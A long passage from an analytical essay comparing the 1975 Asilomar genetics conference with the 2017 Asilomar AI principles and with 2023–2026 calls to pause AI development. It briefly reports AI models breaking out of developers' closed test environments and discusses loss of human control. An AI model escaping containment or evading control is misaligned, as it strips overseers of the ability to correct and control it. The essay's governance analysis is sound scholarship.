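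Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended, saw a problem with the principle on catastrophic risks, which says that planning must be in proportion to a risk's "expected impact". He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that this could mislead people if it means multiplying the size of a disaster by its probability, because the result for a vast but extremely unlikely disaster can be large enough to outweigh every other concern. Lin signed the principles anyway. Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE had already published their own principles, and he valued the new list as a "meta-analysis" that brought such efforts together.

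### The 2017 conference and the ten features of 1975

Few of the ten features listed earlier reappeared in 2017.

| In 1975 | In 2017 | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|
| A pause came first | AI research went on before and after; the institute called for a pause six years later | No |
| Leading members of a small field took the lead | Leading researchers helped to organise the meeting, but their field was large and scattered | Partly |
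| Participants graded containment to match laboratory hazards | Precautions should be in proportion to risk, with no levels or procedures | Only the idea of proportion |
| Organisers excluded weapons and human genetic engineering | Autonomous weapons had a principle of their own, and the programme included ethics and economics | No |
| Journalists attended under an embargo | Attendees agreed to keep talks confidential; the institute later posted recordings if the speaker approved | No |
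| Lawyers warned of liability the evening before the vote | Lawyers joined panels on how to update the law | Partly |
| Eminent scientists voted against the statement | The organisers dropped principles with less than 90 per cent support | No |
| A public funder made the rules binding | Nobody did | No |
| The NIH later relaxed the rules | There were no rules to relax | No |
| Companies were present, and a patent application was little known | Company heads and investors spoke openly, and Musk was one of the sponsors | Yes, and more strongly |

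The most important differences from the biologists' case were that AI researchers had not paused their work and no funder enforced their principles. The biologists had reason to accept rules to end their moratorium, and to obey them to keep their NIH funding. AI researchers could sign the principles without giving anything up, and those who ignored them faced no penalty.

Lin doubted that AI researchers could enforce rules among themselves even if they wanted to. He told Conn that "there is no AI community", only a patchwork of programmers, engineers, roboticists and data scientists. Professional bodies can hold architects and doctors to a code of ethics because those jobs require licences and training, but anyone who can write code can work on AI. Lin thought norms were much better than nothing but expected "a rough ride" if they were the main defence. In 1975, by contrast, Berg could invite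 much of his field to one meeting.

The institute borrowed mostly the format of the 1975 conference, in which invited experts meet for a few days by the sea and publish a text they agree on.

### A second meaning for the name

After 2017, people writing about AI could use "Asilomar" for either the genetics conference or the AI conference. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's entry under that name is about the 23 principles. In 2023, Quartz used the name for the genetics conference and asked what AI researchers could learn from it.

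Some writers link the 2017 principles to the 1975 conference. *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, in the Harvard International Review, says the principles "reiterate the concerns" of the 1975 participants. That is hard to reconcile with the texts, because the AI principles cover ethics and weapons, which the biologists left aside, and contain no laboratory procedures. The shared name makes it easy to assume that the 2017 document continues the 1975 one.

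In 2017 the Future of Life Institute offered the Asilomar principles as goals to aim for, but by 2023 it was using them as a standard that AI companies had failed to meet. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter's second sentence cites the "widely-endorsed Asilomar AI Principles" and repeats the one saying that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and should be planned for with "commensurate care and resources". The institute then complained that this planning was not happening.

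The letter uses the name Asilomar without mentioning the biologists, although their pause would have been a fitting precedent. Its examples of technologies that society has paused are human cloning, heritable changes to human beings, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses or bacteria more dangerous. The writers may have preferred cases in which limits lasted, since recombinant DNA research resumed within months and became an industry.

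In 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still using the principles as a credential. On a short page about its work, *Asilomar AI Principles*, the institute says that it organises "leading, invite-only conferences with AI experts", that the principles came out of one of these, and that people broadly recognise them as formative for later work on AI ethics and governance. The page does not mention the biologists either.

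### Two resolutions in California

California's legislature also endorsed the principles in 2018, through Assembly Concurrent Resolution (ACR) 215, introduced by Assembly member Kevin Kiley. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and dates the introduction to 5 April, the Assembly's approval to 25 June and the Senate's to 30 August. The secretary of state filed it on 7 September as Resolution Chapter 206. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces all 23 principles and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI and for public policy on it. The only background it gives is that researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers met at Asilomar in January 2017.

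In recommending the principles, Kiley told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed them, and that Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had endorsed them. In the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), he says that the resolution will help to reinforce California's "competitive edge". One of the principles is against racing, which makes this an odd recommendation, although that principle concerns cutting corners on safety and does not forbid competition. The institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre called the vote a historic step, but the institute acknowledged that the principles set no enforceable policies or regulations.

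Josh Hoover, another Assembly member, tried to renew the endorsement with ACR 96, which he introduced on 12 June 2023. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis for its members, calls the measure "virtually identical" to the 2018 resolution. The signatories had grown to 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. No organisation registered support or opposition. According to the analysis, the principles are meant to put people's well-being ahead of corporate profits. The principles never mention profits, though one says the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly.

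The Assembly adopted ACR 96 by 74 votes to none on 14 August, from the consent calendar, which legislators use for measures they expect nobody to oppose. The Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August and took no further action. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) gives its status as "Failed", but *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. The AGORA listing is almost certainly a mistake, because the two-year session ended that day and the legislative history shows no Senate vote.

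By then legislators had more than one list of AI principles to choose from. On the day the Senate sent Hoover's measure to committee, the secretary of state filed a different resolution that both houses had passed. LegiScan's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023) shows that this resolution committed the legislature to examining and implementing the principles in the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". California therefore still supported principles for AI in 2023, but it did not endorse the Asilomar ones a second time.

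### Blue and Hogan's argument about democracy

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, connect the two meanings of Asilomar to criticise both. The title refers to Hurlbut's charge that the "Asilomar model" gets democracy wrong. He thinks citizens should work out together what a technology is for, rather than leave the decision solely to the people who stand to profit from it. Under the Asilomar model, experts identify the dangers and write the principles, and the public and regulators come in later to accept the results or try to catch up.

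Blue and Hogan think the institute repeated this model in 2017, with three effects. It promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading concern today, and so drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. It kept the public out of the discussion, since only invited people could shape the agenda and the text. And it strengthened the companies' hold on how society governs AI. They note that the biologists called for a moratorium before their conference, while the institute called for one years after its own.

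Their best evidence for the third effect comes from the biologists. In 2000 Capron, the law professor who had spoken in 1975, helped bring many of the original organisers back to Asilomar. According to Blue and Hogan, the attendees agreed that the old model no longer suited new technologies. Opinion had become too divided for consensus, disputes over genetically modified food had shown that promises of containment did not satisfy the public, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. In 2008 Berg wrote that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible. He warned that once corporate scientists dominate the research, "it will simply be too late". By that standard, the 2017 conference came too late, since so many of its participants worked for AI companies.

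Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint within weeks of the conference. He had criticised the AAAI panel in 2010 and attended the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, but was not invited to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he refused to sign the principles. He wanted companies to tell everyone what their advanced AI systems are for and how they work, whereas the principles require explanations only when a system causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. Beyond that, he wrote, the public "has to trust technology elites" to follow the principles and interpret them reasonably. He added that he and two colleagues would have argued for a stronger principle if any of them had been invited. Their proposal might still have fallen short of the 90 per cent vote it needed, but his case shows how the guest list could affect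 the text.

### How well the argument fits the text

The charge of longtermism fits the principles only in part. Blue and Hogan write that the conference focused on existential risks, which are risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, and on "doomsday speculations". Superintelligence and human-level AI did take up all of Saturday. But only five of the 23 principles fall under longer-term issues, and several others concern problems that already existed in 2017, such as loss of privacy, unexplained decisions in court and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The principles do have gaps, as none deals directly with racial or sexual discrimination by automated systems, the conditions of workers who help to build AI, or AI's effect on the environment. Blue and Hogan are also right that the privacy principle covers data people generate but not data that others collect about them.

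Blue and Hogan make two mistakes about the conference. They give the attendance as more than 1,000, several times the number on Conn's list, and they name Meredith Whittaker among the absent critics of AI, although she is on that list. Kate Crawford, whose work on AI's environmental impact they cite, spoke on the law panel alongside Altman. The American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch also had speakers. The guest list was therefore less one-sided than Blue and Hogan suggest. It was also much smaller than they thought, which strengthens their complaint about exclusion.

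The text of the Asilomar principles supports their critics best on the question of who makes decisions about AI. One principle calls for healthy exchange between researchers and policy-makers, and another for trust among researchers and developers. A third says the designers and builders of advanced AI have "a responsibility and opportunity" to shape its moral implications. Members of the public appear mostly as people who should receive benefits and keep their rights. The closest to a democratic principle is "Non-subversion", which says that those who control highly advanced AI should respect and improve the "social and civic processes" that keep a society healthy. It protects elections and courts from AI, but does not say that voters or judges should help decide which systems companies build. The last principle says superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals", but the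 list includes no way of finding out what those are.

In 1975 the organisers restricted both the subject and the guest list. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited economists, philosophers and lawyers to discuss almost everything about AI, but it still restricted who could attend. This may have made the lack of democracy a worse problem, because a computer scientist has no special authority on how a society should share its wealth, whereas a virologist has some on how to contain a virus.

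A voluntary list takes no decision away from anyone, which is the best reply to Blue and Hogan. The Future of Life Institute offered the principles as goals and as material for debate, and opened them to public comment in its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*. Legislators could endorse the list, as California's did in 2018, or let it drop, as the Senate did in 2023.

The institute has also moved away from self-governance. In the pause letter it said the largest decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders" and asked for new regulators. A statement it published in 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In February 2026 Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said people's safety must not depend on a company's internal policy, and asked lawmakers to write limits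 into law.

This reply is a better defence of the institute's aims than of its method. The public commented after the vote, and Hoover put the same 2017 wording before the Assembly in 2023. Even when elected representatives took part, they adopted the experts' list in full, and Kiley had recommended it to them by naming its signatories.

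## Press comparisons during calls to pause AI, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Other work on AI could continue.

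By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The signatories included the Turing Prize-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Three research scientists at DeepMind signed, as did Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI. The institute's list of prominent signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the companies most likely to train a stronger model.

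The request looks a lot like the one that Berg and ten colleagues made in July 1974.

| | 1974 letter | 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Two types of recombinant DNA experiment | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| For how long | Until scientists could review the hazards, with a meeting proposed for early the next year | At least six months |
| Who signed | Eleven scientists, some of whom did this kind of work | Tens of thousands of people, few of whom could train such a system |
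| Work to do meanwhile | Weigh the hazards and consider a committee at the NIH | Write safety protocols and build up regulation |
| If people refused | No provision | Governments should step in |

The biggest difference is that Boyer and Cohen agreed to put off experiments with a technique they had invented, whereas most of the 2023 signatories were asking somebody else to stop. The signatories also wanted protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" before work resumed, while the biologists went back to work without any such proof.

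Despite the resemblance, the letter mentions the 2017 Asilomar conference but not the biologists, even in its notes. Besides the 2017 principles and the restricted research described earlier, it cites two precedents from AI itself. It quotes OpenAI's remark that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and responds, "That point is now." A note calls the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, a "legal precedent" for requiring safety, although they are not binding.

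At least two signatories, Russell and Selman, had discussed the comparison with the biologists in 2015. The letter's closest link to the biologists is its mention of heritable changes to human beings, a field in which Berg and Baltimore had both joined the 2015 call for restraint. The letter makes no direct comparison with 1974, but journalists soon made one.

### Rules that let the research continue

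Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* begins with the pause letter and discusses what AI researchers could learn from the geneticists. It argues that the 2017 conference produced only principles, and that AI needed an industry-wide agreement on which kinds of research are hazardous and how to limit them, a lesson that has little to do with pausing. This is a sensible reading of the 1975 statement, which was useful because it specified what a biologist should do before a particular experiment. The article also praises scientists who make their doubts public, and likens Berg's committee to Geoffrey Hinton, a leading computer scientist who left Google on 1 May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. But unlike Hinton, who spoke for himself and had to leave his job first, the members of Berg's committee spoke as a group, stayed in their field and held back their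 own work.

Most of the history in the Quartz article comes from a recollection that Berg published in *Nature* in 2008. This includes the voluntary moratorium, the heated sessions in which scientists saw risks in everyone's experiments but their own, the warning that doing nothing would bring legislation, and the safety rules matched to estimated risk. The article also repeats Berg's judgement that the resulting guidelines were "remarkably effective". Because Berg had led the effort, he was well placed to describe it but not to judge whether it had worked.

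The Quartz article's main evidence that the rules worked is that nothing went wrong. Berg wrote that in the 33 years up to 2008, researchers had done "countless experiments with recombinant DNA without reported incident". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal article that argues for regulating AI before its release, includes the number of years when it quotes him. Quartz leaves it out, so Berg seems to vouch for the whole period since 1975. For the years after 2008, Quartz reports that a Google search turned up no headlines expressing concern about splicing DNA. That is hard to believe, given the long quarrel over genetically modified food and the alarm about CRISPR in 2015. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the rules worked if, as Grace found, there was almost no harm to prevent.

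Two other details in the article make the 1975 meeting look more open than it was. The article attributes the conference partly to the "firestorm" that followed the call for a moratorium, but Berg and his colleagues had proposed the meeting in the same letter as the moratorium, before any public reaction. It also counts the press, about 15 per cent of those present, as part of a "potent form of oversight" by the public. Because of the embargo, journalists could only help people judge the result afterwards, which had some value but gave nobody outside the room any influence over it.

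Quartz is more careful about the present, noting that most of the geneticists worked for public institutions and could meet and speak freely, while most AI scientists work for competing companies that keep secrets. OpenAI, for instance, would not describe how it had trained GPT-4. The article calls this a "key difference" but still ends by recommending biotechnology as a model. It never mentions that the NIH could withhold money from laboratories that broke the rules, so a reader might suppose that an industry-wide agreement would be enough.

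A second comparison appeared in the Harvard International Review in 2024. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* attributes it to Saddat Nazir. By then the six months had passed without a pause, AI development had if anything sped up, and Musk had started an AI company after signing the letter. Nazir concluded that a complete pause was not the only workable solution and asked instead for "speed bumps", with strong public oversight and government regulation.

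He drew two lessons from 1975. He took the NIH rules and committees as evidence that oversight need not stop innovation. He took the scientists' motives as a warning, because they had adopted limits partly to keep Congress away, and he did not want AI companies to put their own interests first in the same way. His article is therefore more critical of the biologists than the one in Quartz, and closer to the memory of Asilomar as an escape from oversight. The two lessons fit together reasonably well, because the rules worked by being enforced and so depended less on the good intentions of the people who wrote them.

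The history in Nazir's article is less reliable. He places recombinant DNA technology in the 1950s and 60s, but it was only a few years old in 1975, as Grace notes. The mistake matters for a comparison with AI because his dates imply that the biologists acted a decade or two into the technology's development, when they acted at its very start. He also says the moratorium covered recombinant DNA research in general, but it covered two types of experiment. He lists antibiotic resistance genes among the things the 1975 meeting ruled out. These were a main subject of the moratorium letter, but they were not among the experiments the organisers wanted deferred in 1975.

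Nazir also writes that Congress stood ready to impose strict rules if the scientists failed to agree before the conference ended. Some of the scientists feared legislation, and the lawyers encouraged that fear, but the bills Fredrickson describes came in the years after the meeting. The organisers, not politicians, set the only deadline at Asilomar, and they met it before the political fight began.

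Nazir got some of this history from the earlier Quartz article. Both articles contain the sentence "The 1975 guidelines spread in a way that welcomed oversight", and several other passages in the Harvard International Review follow Quartz closely, including those on the press, private companies and the secrecy around GPT-4. Berg's recollection passed from *Nature* to a news site and then to a student-run journal, and its source became harder to identify each time. Nazir ends as the pause letter does, hoping for a long "AI summer" and warning against rushing unprepared into a "perilous fall", though he had just argued against relying on a complete pause.

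### A reporter from 1975 compares the two letters

Michael Rogers, who had attended the Asilomar conference, compared the pause letter directly with the 1974 moratorium letter in the *Los Angeles Times* of 25 June 2023. According to a note with one reposted copy of the article, he had covered the conference for *Rolling Stone* in a report called "The Pandora's Box Congress". Other websites also reposted the article, often under the headline "DNA scientists once halted their own apocalyptic research", and Rogers put the full text on his own site. In that version, *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, Rogers (2023) calls the 1974 letter a first in the history of science and writes that "now, half a century later, it has happened again".

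His most original argument is that in both cases, scientists wrote a letter about a fairly specific concern and the public then attached much wider fears to it. The biologists had worried about creating new diseases by accident. Soon people were talking about a virus that would kill only one racial group, giant salmon that would escape from fish farms and ruin coastal ecosystems, and a way for the rich to buy cleverer children. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned of monsters. After the pause letter, people likewise imagined total surveillance, a nuclear war started by military AI, and mass unemployment.

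The parallel works better for 1974 than for 2023. The biologists' letter was narrow, and its signatories listed the experiments that worried them. The pause letter was already so broad that the public had little to add. Its signatories asked whether to let machines flood people with propaganda, take over all the jobs, or one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

Rogers describes the meeting well. He remembers younger researchers full of 1960s idealism, contentious sessions, and an implicit fear that if the scientists wrote no rules, Congress would write harsher ones. He also mentions, as Quartz does not, that the NIH enforced the guidelines on anyone who received federal money. He thinks the guidelines worked "well enough". AI seems a harder problem to him because hundreds of private companies work on it, none as easy to regulate as a university, and politicians would probably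 write the rules this time. The European Parliament had approved its draft of the EU's AI Act that month.

Rogers makes a serious mistake about the 2023 letter, however. He puts "AI extinction event" in quotation marks as if the phrase came from the letter, and later calls human extinction its most dramatic concern, but the word "extinction" does not appear in it. The signatories wrote about losing control of civilisation and about machines that might replace people, which could justify a paraphrase but not a quotation. The headline's "apocalyptic" is also misleading about the biologists, because it suggests that they, too, expected catastrophe. Berg told Grace that most of his committee had expected little or no danger, and the biologists had mostly wanted time to rule out something unlikely.

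Rogers then draws a calming conclusion from the history of genetics. Genetic engineering turned out far more complicated than anyone had expected, because many genes contribute to a single disease and diet or stress can alter how genes work. He expects AI to develop as slowly as genetic engineering did. He argues that an AI could cause human extinction only if it ignored its creators' wishes and acted in its own interests, which would require consciousness, and that nobody will build a conscious AI in a few decades. He concludes that there should be plenty of time to work out how to behave responsibly.

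This argument depends on the step from disobedience to consciousness, which he does not defend. The signatories of the pause letter wrote that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the systems that laboratories were building. They did not claim that AI was conscious, and a system can escape control without having any experiences. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime that is otherwise sceptical of AI alarm, mentions that by March 2026 a few models had broken out of the closed environments in which developers were testing them. The history of genetics is also a poor guide to how much time there is, because one technology developing more slowly than people had feared does not mean that AI will.

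The article changed again when the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted it as *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology*. The excerpt keeps the opening on the 1974 letter and the closing reassurance, but leaves out the account of the 1975 meeting, the NIH's role and the reasons why AI is harder to regulate. It refers to "the March letter" without introducing it. The question in the new headline is whether AI researchers should call for a moratorium too. Readers would learn that biologists had once asked for a pause, but not how they used it or who enforced the rules afterwards.

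The letter prompted these writers to mention Asilomar, but they went on to discuss rules, oversight or the time still available. None of them used the 1975 meeting to argue for the six-month pause. In 2023 and 2024, press articles mainly cited it as an example of how scientists had continued risky work, even when the headlines were about stopping.

### An Asilomar for tools already in use

Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, made the comparison in a slide titled *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*. The slide is undated but cites papers from January and March 2026. It gives two examples of harm, then compares AI to recombinant DNA and bugs and says "this stuff is too dangerous to let loose". Under "How to combat?" Crowcroft links to a page about the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. His last line suggests that research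 on HCAI, which usually stands for human-centred AI, may be the answer. The *Dune* reference looks like a joke, and the slide doesn't show what he may have said aloud. His comparison is with the biologists' containment, which neither of his examples fits very well.

The first, "Dumbing Down Doctors", points to *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which studied software developers, not doctors. In randomised experiments, developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly faster on average. The experiments cannot show that doctors lose skills in the same way, though it is reasonable to worry that they might.

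The second, "Bad Vibes in the Dark Web", refers to the cybercrime study. Hughes and colleagues used more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering more than fifteen years, to study how criminals were using AI. They considered two possibilities. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a lone criminal could buy the work of an entire gang as an automated package. In "Vibercrime", chatbots that write code would help more people get started without changing the business much. Their findings were less dramatic than the first possibility and did not fully match even the second. Criminals used AI mostly for bots, fraud and scam messages, and skilled programmers among them used it much as honest programmers do. Beginners got little out of it because ready-made scripts were easier. The safety restrictions on commercial models also seemed to be having some effect.

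That is weak support for calling AI too dangerous to release. The study describes conditions up to early 2026, and AI models have improved since then, so it cannot settle whether later systems are too dangerous. The comparison has a deeper problem, because biological containment let scientists work with an organism before anyone knew whether it was safe outside the lab, while the AI tools in these two studies had already been "let loose" and were being used by developers and criminals. A meeting like Asilomar could set terms for models that companies have not yet released, but it would come too late for the harms on the slide.

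Hughes and colleagues also argue that frightening talk of all-powerful AI can serve the industry, because it makes the technology look important to investors and encourages regulation that only large companies can afford to follow. Critics of the 1975 meeting made a related charge about motives when they called it an attempt to escape oversight. Both charges became more relevant in September 2026, when the companies themselves began asking to slow down.

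### Slowing down as a collective action problem

That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow their work. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, now head of the AI company xAI, agreed. The Conversation's *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks in its headline whether this was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". On 23 October, the public radio show Here & Now introduced *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) by noting that some leaders of the AI race wanted a slowdown "for safety's sake". The "historic pause in scientific research" in its full title is presumably the biologists' moratorium.

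The lesson people looked for in the 1975 Asilomar conference changed. In 2023 most of those who wanted a pause did not run the leading laboratories, so writers asked what rules the laboratories should accept. By the autumn of 2026, the people running the laboratories said they wanted to slow down, and the harder question was why they did not simply do so. This shift follows from the change in who was asking for a pause, but the evidence for it in the press is thin. It rests largely on how one broadcast presented its subject, and Crowcroft's slide from the same year is still about danger and containment.

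One answer is that slowing down is a collective action problem, in which everybody would be better off if they all cooperated, but each has a reason to leave the cooperating to others. For example, two companies might each have to decide whether to pause, with the result for the first company scored from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 3 | 0 |
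| The company continues | 4 | 1 |

If the rival pauses, the company does better by continuing, because it takes the lead and gets 4 instead of 3. If the rival continues, the company still does better by continuing, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The rival faces the same scores, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to pause together and get 3. Good intentions don't help much unless they change the scores.

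If the heads of AI companies really believe that racing could end in disaster for everyone, they may value taking the lead less than a joint pause. Each would then prefer to pause as long as the others did, but they would lack confidence in each other. This helps to explain why the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all the key actors. They had seen the problem of competition, but the articles that followed paid more attention to who employs AI researchers than to whether rivals could trust one another.

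On this view, the story of 1974 is more about why nobody broke the moratorium than about conscience. The biologists competed fiercely, and the first to do a forbidden experiment might have gained a great deal. But the field was small, and scientists earned credit mainly by publishing, so a secret experiment offered little reward. The wait also had an end in sight, because a meeting had already been proposed. The NIH's power over funding is a less likely explanation for the moratorium itself, since the NIH adopted its first rules only after Asilomar. That power does help explain why people followed the rules later.

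AI companies lack most of these advantages. A company can profit from a better model without publishing how it works, and it may not know when a pause would end. Countries find it even harder to trust one another, and the biologists' agreement could not have revealed the secret Soviet weapons programme. The moratorium is good evidence that competitors can hold back when they can see what the others are doing, but it is little help in predicting what happens when they can't.

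A company could also pause without waiting for the others. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving defended this idea against the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against pausing alone. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that a company could stop its research on more capable models and define the pause to suit its own teams. It would move its staff to products and to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and would resume training if its pause did not lead others to join. In terms of the table, the company would risk the score of 0 for only a limited time, to find out whether its rivals would also pause.

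Promising to pause only if rivals do sounds safer for a company than pausing first, but Irving doubts that it is always easier to arrange. A company that pauses first at least knows that its own pause is real, while one that made a conditional promise would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped. It would then have to act on its reading of their intentions, which companies seldom do.

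The press comparisons of 2023 and 2024 all overlooked that Berg had deferred his own recombinant DNA experiment well before the moratorium, without asking any competitor to do the same. He kept his laboratory busy with other work, much as Irving would have a company do. His deferral didn't stop anyone else, but when he asked his colleagues to wait in 1974, he had already done so himself.

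## Which precedents company heads and public officials cite

Journalists have compared AI companies with the biologists of 1975. Few heads of those companies appear to have done so, though some may have mentioned 1975 in passing. When company heads propose limits on AI, they usually cite nuclear inspection, aviation or banking as models. The clearest exception is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped to organise the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and sat on a panel at Asilomar in 2017.

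### Suleyman's appeal to Asilomar

Suleyman (2023), by then running another company, Inflection AI, presents the biologists in *The Coming Wave* as an example of inventors setting limits on their own invention. In his version, Berg gathered scientists in 1973 because he worried about what genetic engineering might unleash, and they asked whether to start engineering human beings. Two years later a larger group returned and set "moral limits on what experiments could take place". Suleyman then describes the two AI conferences, calls Asilomar a "symbolic venue", and writes that people will need to return "again and again to the spirit—and letter—of Asilomar".

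Suleyman wrongly presents the 1975 Asilomar meeting, which was about laboratory safety, as a moral debate, and this makes it look like a better model for AI than it was. The 1973 meeting was about tumour viruses, and in 1975 the organisers kept human genetic engineering off the programme. In *Warnings*, a book about experts who foresee disasters, the former White House adviser Richard Clarke (2017) reports that Berg told him, "We never discussed ethics", and said they had left it out on purpose.

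It is also unclear which Asilomar he wants people to return to. The sentence comes between his account of the 2017 principles, which he signed, and a passage on the Hippocratic oath. If he means the principles, following their "letter" would mean pursuing 23 aims that nobody enforces. If he means 1975, it would mean deferring some experiments, grading the rest by risk, and accepting rules from a funder that could withhold money. The surrounding passages suggest that he mainly wants researchers to develop a culture of responsibility, which would be much less demanding for a company than the biologists' rules were for a laboratory.

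*AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future*, a hostile review from the Center for Genetics and Society, takes the sentence to be about the 1975 meeting. It says Asilomar produced guidelines that "fueled the biotechnology industry" and made quite a few scientists millionaires. The reviewer wrongly says that neither AI conference appears in the book, and so misses the ambiguity. But the remark about millionaires shows why the comparison can backfire for someone in Suleyman's position. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $400 million, and a reader who remembers Asilomar as self-serving will not be reassured by a wealthy founder's praise for it.

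Besides citing Asilomar as a lesson for researchers, Suleyman used the Cold War as a lesson for governments. According to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he used the launch of his book to argue that governments should license powerful AI systems, and said that keeping control of AI would take a long-range plan like the one for the Cold War. He calls this "containment", meaning control over powerful technologies in general, whereas the biologists meant keeping an organism inside a laboratory. Axios associates the word with American policy towards the Soviet Union and with nuclear power.

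Barrat (2013), in *Our Final Invention*, reports that the inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil also cites the "Asilomar Guidelines" as a precedent for dealing with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at all intellectual work. Barrat thinks the most important guideline was an agreement to use only bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. That overstates the 1975 rules, which required weakened bacteria only for the riskier experiments.

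Biologists have used the name more deliberately. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing, told Isaacson (2021) for *The Code Breaker* that she wanted Berg and Baltimore at the 2015 Napa meeting because they would provide "a direct link to Asilomar and a stamp of credibility". The organisers of the 2017 AI conference may have wanted something similar, since Ord (2020) says in *The Precipice* that they chose the site to echo the genetics conference. Altman and Amodei both attended in 2017 but later turned to other precedents for governing AI.

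### Nuclear inspectors and aircraft

In May 2023 Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency they proposed would inspect AI systems above some level of capability, restrict how companies deploy them and require audits. They named synthetic biology as another technology with comparable risks, but took their model from nuclear energy.

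Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Suleyman signed it, as did Horvitz, who in 2009 had explained the symbolism of Asilomar. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war shows how serious the signatories thought the danger was but not who should do what, whereas the IAEA comparison at least describes an institution.

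Amodei chose a different model in June 2026. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, begins with Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature of *The Lord of the Rings*, to illustrate how slowly political institutions react to AI. His main analogy, however, is with aircraft. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he wants a body like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, looking for four dangers:

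- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could block a model that failed. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism.

His proposal and the 1975 statement both require precautions before anyone knows how much harm will follow, and both sort the work into classes in advance. But a biologist in 1975 could look up an experiment in a scheme written by fellow biologists, while an aircraft maker needs approval from an official who can refuse it.

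The aviation model is also national, but the danger may cross borders. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that Amodei wants democratic countries to lead and coordinate on AI. In a reply to the June essay, the Toda Peace Institute argues that this is only a beginning. It recommends drawing on decades of arms control between rivals with little trust, and giving the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body that represents more than one coalition. The biologists of 1975 came from many countries but did not have to solve this problem, because they were agreeing on how to work safely in their own laboratories and set up no way to check on a hostile state.

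### The employees' statement of July 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Society might then need "the option to buy time". But every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

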